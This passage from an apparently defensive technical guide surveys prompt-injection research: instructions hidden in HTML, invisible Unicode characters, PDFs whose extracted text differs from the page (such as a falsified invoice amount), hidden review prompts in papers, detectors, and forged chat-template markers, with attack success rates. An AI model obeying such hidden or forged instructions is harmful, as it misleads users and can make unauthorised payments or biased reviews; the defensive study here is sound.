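Overall accuracy barely changed, since most of the pages were harmless and easy to recognize in any format. But the agent caught nearly five percentage points fewer phishing pages with plain text than with Markdown. Across repeated Markdown runs, the share caught had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that plain text removes useful cues such as headings and links. This makes sense for phishing, because a link to the wrong address may be the best evidence. The agent also had separate tools for links and screenshots, which may have made up for some of the loss. The result is a weaker guide to questions about delivery charges, because the answers are in the text itself.

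Markdown also worked well for tables. When Alonso and Lapata replaced HTML tables with Markdown in their financial documents, the prompts used 8% to 17% fewer tokens, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.7 points.

HTML has a clearer advantage for agents that operate a page by clicking buttons and filling in forms. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compares it with the accessibility tree, a compact list of a page's buttons, links and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with HTML, and GPT-5.1's gain was larger when it reasoned for longer. Weaker open models often did worse with HTML. The HTML in this test also included information about the page's layout, so the gain may not come from the tags alone.

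### Text that people do not see

A web page can contain text that a model reads but human readers never notice, and much of that text is harmless. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A coding agent receives the raw Markdown of these posts, which can include HTML comments that GitHub hides when it displays the formatted text. About 4.9 million of these posts, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, but this figure doesn't show how many contained attacks.

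Attackers do use the same methods, however. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* lists 851 pages, on 788 sites, that put an injection in an element no more than one pixel wide or high. Another 281 pages use styles that stop the element from being displayed. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that PDF files offer similar hiding places.

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) tests whether models act on such text, using 282 web pages built for the study, such as blogs, product lists and privacy policies. Half were clean. The other half had the same visible content plus an instruction in one of eight hiding places, chosen at random for each page. A headless browser loaded each page, and the model received the full source and the visible text, with a request for a one-paragraph summary. Verma and Yadav read the summaries to judge whether the instruction had taken effect.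 In one case, an instruction in the metadata of a page of customer reviews made the model write its summary in the style of a pirate.

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the metadata | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |
| Element switched off by styles, image description, screen-reader label, encoded attribute | 0 | 0 |
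| All, of 140 pages | 41 (29.3%) | 22 (15.7%) |

Both models sometimes obeyed text that no visitor could see. The differences between hiding places are harder to interpret. If the hiding places were used about equally often, each had 17 or 18 pages, so instructions in the metadata worked on Llama almost every time. The switched-off element never worked, although its source differs from that of the transparent element only in a style setting. One possible reason is that the browser's visible text included the transparent letters, so the model received that instruction twice. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

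The experiment gave the models the raw page source. A tool that passed on only the browser's visible text would have removed the metadata, comments and scripts, which account for 31 of Llama's 41 failures and 13 of Gemma's 22. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) includes such a cleaning step among its defences, which keeps the visible text and removes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes.

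Cleaning a page this way can also remove useful text, because web designers hide text for good reasons too, for example in tabs, menus and answers that open with a click. On the Hallam Paper page, the charge for islands is in a hidden paragraph, and the restriction to deliveries in Ireland is in an image description. A tool author can have a headless browser open such sections before it reads the page, but no general rule separates useful hidden text from an attack. The author can also label the page as untrusted.

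### Characters without a visible shape

Text can be invisible even when no tag or style hides it. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, gives every character a number known as a code point. A font supplies the glyph, the shape that appears on the screen. Some code points have no glyph of their own because their job is to change how neighbouring characters look or join. A tokenizer doesn't use fonts. It works on the bytes that represent each code point, so a character without a glyph produces token ids like any other:

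| Character | Code point | Bytes | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital A | U+0041 | 41 | A |
| Tag version of capital A | U+E0041 | F3 A0 81 81 | Nothing |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B | Nothing |
| Variation selector 17 | U+E0100 | F3 A0 84 80 | Nothing |

The tag characters duplicate the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks in a range that almost no font displays. Each one's numeric code is a fixed amount higher than that of its visible counterpart, so subtracting that amount recovers the visible character. Since 2024, security researchers have documented several leading models reading these characters as ordinary text and following instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

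Variation selectors change the appearance of the character before them, but they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several tokenizers turn more than 90% of the 256 selectors into four token ids each. These tokenizers probably have no entry for the whole character and use one id per byte, since 240 of the selectors are four bytes long. An invisible character can therefore take up more tokens than an English word.

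Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but some of the 130 could still show up in other browsers or editors.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

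*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions that people can't see. Graves took 30 trivia questions and inserted an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. One encoding used a tag character for each letter. The other wrote each letter as eight binary digits, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters.

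For each encoding there were four conditions. In the first, the model got no hint. In the second, the system prompt mentioned that certain code points contained a hidden instruction. In the third, it also explained how to decode them. The fourth gave the same explanation, but the hidden text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With a control version that had no hidden text, this made nine versions of each question, or 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. The table shows how often a model gave only the hidden answer:

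| Model | Without tool | With tool | Binary encoding | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool. With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the characters, which is much easier than decoding them token by token.

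Graves concludes that OpenAI's models respond to the binary encoding and Anthropic's to tag characters. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, since it followed 69% to 70% of the binary instructions when it had the tool and a hint, but almost none in tag characters. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48% to 68% of the binary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, since it followed binary instructions slightly more often than those in tag characters. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain the pattern. OpenAI's servers might also remove tag characters before the model receives them, and outside testing can't determine which explanation is correct.

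The averages in the table overstate the risk to the assistant that reads Hallam Paper's website. They include three conditions in which the system prompt told the model about the hidden text, and someone who controls only a web page can't change the system prompt. Without hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions when they had no tool, and between 0% and 11% when they had one. These rates are closer to the risk from an ordinary web page than the higher ones, which show what the models can decode when asked. Still, 11% is a lot for an agent that can run code and reads hundreds of pages. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures could be quite different for current ones.

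Graves also compares polite and aggressive instructions, but he tested them under different conditions. The aggressive wording, a command to ignore earlier instructions, was tested only with full decoding rules in the prompt, while the figures for the polite wording include runs without hints. This difference may account for all of Claude Sonnet's apparent rise from 43.7% to 59.6%. For Claude Opus and GPT-5.2, the aggressive wording reduced the rate even with the decoding rules, which is better evidence that their training makes them resist such language.

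### The cost of stripping invisible characters

The obvious defence is to delete invisible characters before the text reaches the tokenizer. Unlike a warning in the prompt, this doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because the model can't follow characters it never receives. It takes a few lines of code, but many of these characters have legitimate uses:

| Character | Legitimate use | Effect of deleting it |
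|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | Letter forms in Indic scripts, combined emoji | Wrong letter forms; a family emoji splits into separate people |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian spelling | Letters that should stay apart run together |
| Zero-width space | Possible line breaks in Thai and Khmer | Lines may break in the wrong place |
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Each becomes a plain black flag |
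| Variation selectors | Choice between a plain symbol and an emoji, variants of Chinese characters | The symbol or character may change its look |

Both characters in Graves's binary encoding are in this table, so a filter that deletes them everywhere would damage ordinary Persian and Thai text. Tag characters are much easier to filter. They have almost no use today apart from the three flags, so most developers can delete them all.

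*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* deletes control characters and applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces unusual variants of a character with the common one. NFKC helps against some look-alike letters, but not Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. It can also change the meaning of data by turning a raised 3 into an ordinary 3, so that an order for 10³ sheets of paper becomes an order for 103.

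Graves recommends that filters look for zero-width characters in patterns that suggest an encoding and leave the rest alone. The detector in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* takes roughly this approach. It flags all tag characters, but it flags zero-width characters only inside words or in runs, and variation selectors only in clusters. Runs are suspicious because hiding a sentence takes hundreds of zero-width characters, and normal text rarely needs two in a row. However, Persian and several Indic scripts use single zero-width characters inside words, so a filter has to consider the script before deleting them.

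If the company deals only with suppliers who write in Latin script, it can delete all these characters and lose little more than some emoji. If it also has suppliers in Iran or India, the tool should apply the narrower rule and keep an unchanged copy of each name. Otherwise the model may search the accounts for a stripped name and find no invoices, even though the stripped name looks almost the same as the original on screen.

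## PDF files: when the extracted text differs from the page

Hallam Paper sends its invoices as PDF files, and the assistant has a tool that reads them. A PDF page consists mostly of drawing commands. A command that writes text selects a font, gives a position and lists numbers called character codes. To display the page, a program looks up each code in the font and draws the matching glyph. It can do this without any information about which letter the glyph represents.

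A text extractor does need to know, because its job is to recover the text so that other software can search it, copy it or put it in a prompt. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, give the order in which an extractor resolves a character code:

1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, which is a table that translates character codes into Unicode text, the extractor uses the entry for that code.
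2. Without such a map, the extractor finds the code in the font's encoding table, which gives the name of a glyph, and then looks up that name in a standard list to get the character.
3. If the font has no encoding information either, the extractor treats the code itself as a Unicode code point.

Extractors fill in missing or ambiguous information differently, so the same file can produce different text in different programs. A PDF can also attach replacement text, called ActualText, to a passage, for example so that a screen reader can read out a decorated letter. Some extractors return the replacement, while others return the passage's own characters.

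Suppose the amount on an invoice begins with a 1, stored as code 49. The font draws code 49 as a 1, and the ToUnicode map translates it into the character 1. The page and the extracted text match only because the program that made the file set up both mappings correctly. The PDF standard doesn't require them to match. It separates drawing from extraction so that people can search and copy text even when a font uses unusual codes.

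### A two-column page in the wrong order

The text can be wrong without any fault in the fonts and without an attacker. Suppose Hallam Paper prints its terms in two columns:

```
Payment is due          We accept returns
within 30 days.         within 14 days.
```

An extractor that reads straight across the page returns this:

```
Payment is due We accept returns within 30 days. within 14 days.
```

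Every word is there, but a model could easily conclude that the company has 30 days to return goods.

A PDF stores a position for each piece of text, but it doesn't have to record where a column or paragraph begins. The program that made the file often writes the pieces in an order that differs from the reading order. An extractor can follow the stored order or sort the pieces by position, and either method can fail. Sorting can fail because columns of prose are read downwards and most tables across, even though their text may be arranged on the page in much the same way.

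Liu and Ming tested this with a small grid that people would read row by row as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stored it column by column, and half of the 16 PDF tools returned A, C, E, B, D, F. Such layouts also occur in harmless files. A scanner they wrote found an ambiguous reading order in 3.1% of 4,722 academic papers and 1.5% of 5,000 PDFs from the web.

### Split-view PDFs

An attacker can create such differences on purpose. Liu and Ming call the result a split-view PDF, a file whose extracted text differs in meaning from the page a person sees. They define two conditions that an extractor should meet. If V is the set of claims a person can see on the page, and X is the set of claims in the extracted text, then:

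- **Soundness:** X contains no material claim that is absent from V or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** X omits no claim in V whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. The two-column example fails both conditions, because the extracted text appears to allow returns for 30 days and no longer clearly gives the 14-day limit.

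To find ways of breaking these conditions, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard. A language model suggested places where programs might interpret a file differently, and the researchers generated test files for 532 groups of such cases. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different images or text, and in 72 of these the text differed. After merging cases with the same cause and discarding unstable ones, they had 25 extraction gaps in four families:

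| Family | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The font draws one character and its map gives another |
| Hidden text | 11 | White letters on a white page |
| Reading order | 3 | The file stores a table by column, but people read it by row |
| Font decoding | 8 | A font has no ToUnicode map and its glyphs have misleading names, so a page that shows ABC yields CAB |

A semantic override could change the amount extracted from an invoice. If the map translated code 49 into a 7, the page would still show €1,240.50, but the extracted text would contain €7,240.50. Since the map applies to every 1 in that font, invoice number 00417 would also become 00477, which might reveal the change. With ActualText, an attacker can change one amount without affecting digits elsewhere.

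All 16 tools had gaps. Among the ten that can both display pages and extract text, the number of gaps that worked ranged from nine for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for PDFium. Acrobat's count is low partly because it failed to export any text from several of the font tests. The other six tools only convert documents to text, and between 10 and 20 gaps worked on them.

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial services that accept PDF files. Each file's text contained a false claim or a false answer that did not appear on the page. For instance, one page showed the review code LARK-27, but the file's text read LARK-27XQ9. The prompts were ordinary requests to summarize the document or answer a question about it, and the false text contained no commands.

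| Service | Gaps that worked through the API | Gaps that worked in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Liu and Ming counted a gap as working if it succeeded in at least one of ten calls to the API, the interface through which a developer's software sends files to the service. This rule is generous, but most results were stable. Of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 trials with the gaps removed from the files, no model gave the false claim or answer.

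These counts measure how many methods work, not how likely an attack is. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a service with 12 gaps is not necessarily much safer than one with 21. All the API results are for one-page files and for services as they were in March 2026, and some providers may have changed their software since.

### The same model with different PDF software

The same model can give different results on different services, because other software usually reads the PDF first. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's own API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure version no longer returned text placed off the page, nearly invisible tiny text or text squashed to zero height, and it got one of the reading-order tests right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 gaps through both Anthropic's API and Amazon's cloud.

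More capable models had no fewer gaps when the same software prepared their input. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in capability but had the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.5 had three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, and those three involved the same kinds of hidden text that Azure had removed. This suggests that OpenAI changed its PDF software, though a model that had learned to ignore such text could produce the same result.

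Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem either. Liu and Ming examined the input that two popular desktop programs gave their models, and found the false text for 16 gaps with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio.

When developers build their own assistant, their choice of PDF library affects which view of a document reaches the model. LangChain, a common framework for such applications, offers several PDF loaders. Given a page that showed "ABC", seven of them returned ABC, CAB, a string of internal glyph names, or nothing. The outputs from this file and one other test file were enough to tell all seven apart. A developer can use such files to find out which view the model receives, although a commercial service may process the text further and make the result less clear.

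### Filters for hidden text

A filter for hidden text looks for signs that people can't see the text, such as a tiny font or a colour that matches the background. It has nothing to remove when all the text is visible. In the invoice with the altered map, the amount is in black type of normal size. If a filter did delete it, the prompt would have no amount instead of a false one. The text is also visible in reading-order gaps and most font-decoding gaps, so filtering can't address 14 of the 25.

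Filters also miss much hidden text. In the default configuration that Liu and Ming tested, OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in protection against prompt injection, removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text. It let through the other eight, along with one semantic override and two reading-order gaps. Kimi's software removed most hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, as in the review code example. Such characters could do more damage than a whole paragraph if they were extra digits on an invoice.

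### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Most documented cases of hidden text in real PDFs are simple. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden prompts in research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian Magazine gives the number of papers as 17, all preprints on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. The researchers had used white or tiny letters to ask any language model reviewing their paper for a favourable review.

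Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of these hidden instructions and found 18 papers that contained them. In ten papers, the authors asked only for a positive review. In three they asked the model to recommend acceptance, and in two they asked for both. In the other three they gave detailed instructions for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number may be higher, because authors could have included hidden instructions in the version they submitted to a conference and deleted them before posting the paper publicly.

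Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using a language model. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a trap, and these instructions all benefited the authors. He also points out that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

The evidence on whether these instructions worked is mixed. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) put one of the real instructions into two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. The ratings were already high without the instruction, so they had little room to rise. Instructions that Collu and colleagues designed themselves generally worked on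 GPT-4o.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran a much larger test on 1,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. He placed a short statement before the text of each paper, calling it either very good or very bad and asking for scores to match. The table shows the share of reviews that favoured acceptance, for six of the ten models:

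| Model | No statement | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers favoured acceptance 43% of the time. Several models accepted nearly every paper even without a statement, so the last column is better evidence of how far the text could control them. Llama and DeepSeek barely reacted, but they also failed to follow the legitimate instructions. More than half of their ratings were not on the conference's scale.

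Keuper added the statements after extraction, so these figures apply only if extraction preserves the statements. In his separate check of this, ChatGPT and the PDF library PyMuPDF returned white and tiny text, but Gemini's web service did not.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested hidden instructions that a filter for white text would miss. They altered a font so that readers saw ordinary words, such as a copyright notice, while the extracted text contained a request for a positive review. They tried this on 898 papers with 12 models, including GPT-5.4. A substantial share of the low-scoring papers rose to a rating that would normally mean acceptance, though the effect varied sharply between model families.

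Conference organizers have since used hidden instructions themselves. In each paper submitted to ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, they hid a request that any model-written review include two phrases. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The method detected 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and the organizers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. In trials before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden request more than 80% of the time. The organizers suspect that the rate depended partly on how each model read the PDF.

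NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer saw the hidden request when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the authors, rather than the conference, had put it there, and initially rejected the paper.

### What a detector can no longer check

Suppose the text extracted from a Hallam Paper invoice includes a sentence asking for immediate approval. The company may have printed it under the total, where a bookkeeper would see it, or in white beyond the edge of the page. The extracted sentence is the same either way. Converting the file to plain text discards the positions, colours, sizes, layers, annotations and font glyphs that could show someone hid the sentence, so a detector that receives only the text has to judge it by its wording.

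PhantomLint (Murray, 2025) detects hidden instructions in PDF and HTML files by working on the original document. It first searches each block of text for phrases that resemble instructions to a model. If it finds one, it renders the smallest part of the page that contains the block and applies optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image. It then removes the words that OCR found from the extracted text. Any suspicious words left over are probably hidden. This works for many hiding methods because the program only checks whether the words are missing from the image, not why.

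Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 available papers that ICML accepted in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms caused by OCR misreading letters or very small print. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, mostly CVs and preprints, and raised no alarm on six documents with visible instructions. Checking an ICML paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop.

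The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well PhantomLint would do against a careful attacker. Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. Collu and colleagues disguised their instructions by splitting keywords or substituting look-alike letters, and the models still followed them. Murray chose the ICML papers because the organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

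Even a perfect list of phrases would not protect the company from a false amount. PhantomLint applies OCR only to text that resembles an instruction, so it would not check €7,240.50. Comparing every word would catch the false amount but take longer. In Liu and Ming's tests, drawing the pages and applying OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic paper, while their own scanner, which looks for suspicious structures in the file, took less than 0.3 seconds.

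That scanner is fast enough to check every incoming file, but it can't establish whether a file is an attack. It flagged fonts with high confidence in 6.8% of the academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these cases, and all were harmless. Most were flagged because typesetting software often leaves out the ToUnicode map. The scanner is useful for deciding which files need the slower comparison with the page.

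*CrackedPDFs* tests whether a detector can learn to combine a file's structure with its words. The benchmark has 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents; 9,774 of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction and 19,548 are harmless. The harmless files include altered copies of the same documents, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing that a program has modified a file. All versions of a document are in the same data split, so a detector can't train on one version and be tested on another.

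The main detector is a hybrid of PDF features and extracted text from which the researchers had removed known markers. On 2,919 test files it caught 971 of the 973 attacks and raised 78 false alarms. Researchers often summarize such results as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 971 / (2 × 971 + 78 + 2) = 0.960

Other detectors scored lower, with one exception:

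| Detector | Information it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hand-written rules | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| TF-IDF model | Extracted text, with markers | 1.000 |

The perfect score came from a simple text-only model that weights each word by how often it occurs. The generator had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker so that the researchers could check their files. An audit showed that these markers and other artificial phrases were among the words with the most weight. The model had learned to recognize the generator's output, so its score is no reason to expect it to catch a real attacker, who would not add those markers.

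PromptGuard, an existing classifier from Meta, caught only a quarter of the attacks from the text. *CrackedPDFs* presents this as a sign of how much evidence text extraction removes. But the hybrid had also trained on files from the same generator, while PromptGuard was a general-purpose model. The published comparison doesn't include a text-only model trained on the cleaned text, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the PDF structure from the benefit of that training.

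The hybrid's reported accuracy on the attacks and their altered harmless copies implies that almost all of its 78 false alarms came from those 973 copies, and very few from untouched originals. The false-alarm rate on the copies would then be about 8%. How often the hybrid would raise a false alarm in an accounts department depends on how many ordinary invoices resemble the altered copies. All the test documents were artificial and one page long. The hybrid also failed to detect some attacks. When an instruction was spread over the text as an acrostic, it scored the attack higher than its harmless copy only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

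### Reading the page as an image

The tool can draw every page as an image and discard the file's own text, instead of looking for differences. A model that accepts images can read the page directly, or OCR can turn the image back into text. White letters on a white page and text beyond the edge then disappear, and a false ToUnicode map has no effect because nothing reads it. In Keuper's test, Mistral's OCR service returned white and tiny text when it received the PDF, but not when it received an image of the page.

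This is the most complete of the defences Liu and Ming examined, but it has limits. An image keeps the layout of a two-column page, but software can still read the columns in the wrong order. OCR can also read text that people can't. Murray found that the OCR program in PhantomLint recognized letters one shade away from a white background, so he had to blur areas of low contrast first. An image also lacks link addresses and other data that a person might get by clicking.

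Sending the page as an image can also cost more, as it did with the telecommunications tables. Smaller images use fewer tokens, but models misread numbers when the resolution is too low, which on an invoice is as harmful as reading false ones.

The cost may explain a change that Liu and Ming observed in Gemini's web chat. None of the 25 gaps worked there on a one-page file, which suggests that the service was reading images. They then added harmless pages in front of the page with the false text:

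| Length of the file | Gaps that worked |
|---|---|
| 1 page | 0 |
| 40 pages | 0 |
| 80 pages | 0 |
| 120 pages | 21 |

At 120 pages, the service apparently switched to extracted text, and more gaps between the text and the page could be exploited than through Gemini's API. Users received no notice of the change. Liu and Ming could not inspect Google's software, so they inferred the switch from the answers, and they did not determine the exact length that triggers it. An attacker who knew of such a limit could get around the protection by making the file longer.

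The company can avoid this uncertainty by converting the pages to images itself before it sends anything to the model. Most invoices have only a page or two, so the cost is small. It can also extract the text and compare the invoice number, amount and bank details with what OCR reads from the image. If they differ, a bookkeeper should look at the page before anyone pays. This comparison would catch the €7,240.50, but not an instruction that Hallam Paper prints in ordinary black type, because that appears in both the extracted text and the image.

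## Chat templates and reserved tokens

Hallam Paper's invoice includes a printed request for immediate approval, which reaches the model inside a tool message. The chat template adds role markers around that message, and only these markers show that the request came from a tool and not from the developer or the user.

Most chat templates are small programs in Jinja, a language for generating text from data. Kimi K2, an open model from the company Moonshot AI, has one. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the project behind a common program for running open models, prints fragments of the prompts it produces. In plain words, with square brackets for the markers, the pattern is:

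```
for each message:
    write [role], the name of the role, [end of header]
    write the content
    write [end of message]
if the model should answer next:
    write [assistant], "assistant", [end of header]
```

If the markers were ordinary text, such as a line reading "System:", a supplier could type the same line into an invoice's note field, and the rest of the note would look like a message from the developer. Escaping would not reliably prevent this delimiter collision, because a model does not apply fixed parsing rules to its input.

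With reserved tokens, the template marks each boundary with a token id that ordinary text should never produce. The note can then contain any characters without starting a new message, but only if the tokenizer never encodes any of the note's text as one of those ids.

### One marker with two encodings

Many tokenizers don't keep reserved tokens out of the supplier's note, because a Jinja template produces text, not token ids. The template writes each marker as a string of characters, and the tokenizer later replaces those strings with reserved ids throughout the finished prompt, including the note. If the supplier typed a marker's characters, the tokenizer can't tell them from the template's own.

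Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, give an example from the Qwen3 models. The marker that opens a message has 12 characters. The tokenizer can encode them as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both versions convert back into the same 12 characters. A developer who reads the logs would see no difference. The software that runs the model, and its settings, decide which version the model receives:

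| Software | Marker text inside a tool's output |
|---|---|
| vLLM 0.11.0 | Becomes the reserved token |
| Hugging Face tokenizers, with an option for splitting special tokens | Becomes ordinary tokens, if the configuration declares the marker special |
| tiktoken, with its check for special tokens | Causes an error |
| vLLM's software for Kimi K3 | Stays ordinary content |

The last row describes a newer design. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that for this model, Moonshot AI replaced the Jinja template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. The program adds the boundary tokens itself, so it doesn't have to search the finished text for them.

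### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ChatInject

InjecAgent is one of two 2024 benchmarks that researchers often use to measure attacks delivered through tool output. In each case, the model receives a user's task, a set of tools and a simulated tool response that contains an injected instruction. The instruction is to use a harmful tool in the 510 direct-harm cases and to send the user's data to the attacker in the 544 data-stealing cases. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool after reading the response.

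AgentDojo runs the whole task in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel agency or office. The tools run, and the agent can take several steps. One program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. In an accounts version of InjecAgent, a call to the payment tool would count as a successful attack, whereas in AgentDojo the payment would have to go through. Success rates on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

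Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, used both benchmarks to test an attack that imitates the chat template. The ordinary version of the attack puts an attention-grabbing sentence and an instruction in the tool output as plain text. The imitation wraps the sentence in the model's system markers and the instruction in its user markers. Both roles rank above tool output, so the forged markers raise the apparent rank of the attacker's text. The table shows attack success rates for six open models:

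| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, imitation | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |

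The imitation worked better for every model on both benchmarks, though Grok-2 gained only 1.2 points on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which separates the roles only lightly and so gives an attacker less to imitate.

A longer version of the attack used a seven-turn conversation in which a forged user and a forged assistant gradually agree on the attacker's request. It succeeded in 52.3% of the InjecAgent cases on average with template markers, but in only 7.7% with plain role names, about half the rate of the simple plain-text attack. The conversation added little on this benchmark unless markers made it look like real turns. On AgentDojo, however, it reached about 20% even in plain text, so the markers do not explain all of its success.

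The attacks often disrupted the user's task as well. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain-text attack and 35.0% under the imitation attack. The user might notice that the agent has stopped answering the question, but by then it may already have followed the attacker's instructions.

It is less clear whether the markers' text or their token ids matter. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of the injected instructions when they were wrapped in its own template's markers, and at most 0.3% when they were wrapped in those of six other models. The other models' markers have different text, and GLM-4.5's tokenizer would also encode most of them as ordinary tokens. Another test in *ChatInject* has the same ambiguity, because replacing the template's letters with Unicode look-alikes changed both the text and the token ids. The replacement lowered the success rate on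 Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as in plain text.

### The same text with different token ids

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by keeping the text identical and changing only its encoding. Their forged text closes the tool message, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user message. They ran it in these conditions:

| Condition | Text | Markers | Number of tokens |
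|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Forged template | Reserved tokens | Lowest of the three forged versions |
| Split | Same | Ordinary tokens | 7 to 33 more |
| Matched | Same | Reserved tokens | Same as Split |
| Plain words | Role names written as words | None | Varies |

A direct comparison of Reserved and Split would change two things, because splitting the markers removes the reserved tokens and also makes the prompt longer. The Matched condition controls for the length. It keeps the reserved markers but breaks ordinary words at the start of the tool response into smaller pieces until the token count equals that of Split. The effect of the reserved tokens is then

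gap = success rate with Matched − success rate with Split

For GLM-4.5 on the direct-harm cases, the gap is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues tested four model families on 400 cases of each type and ran every condition three to five times:

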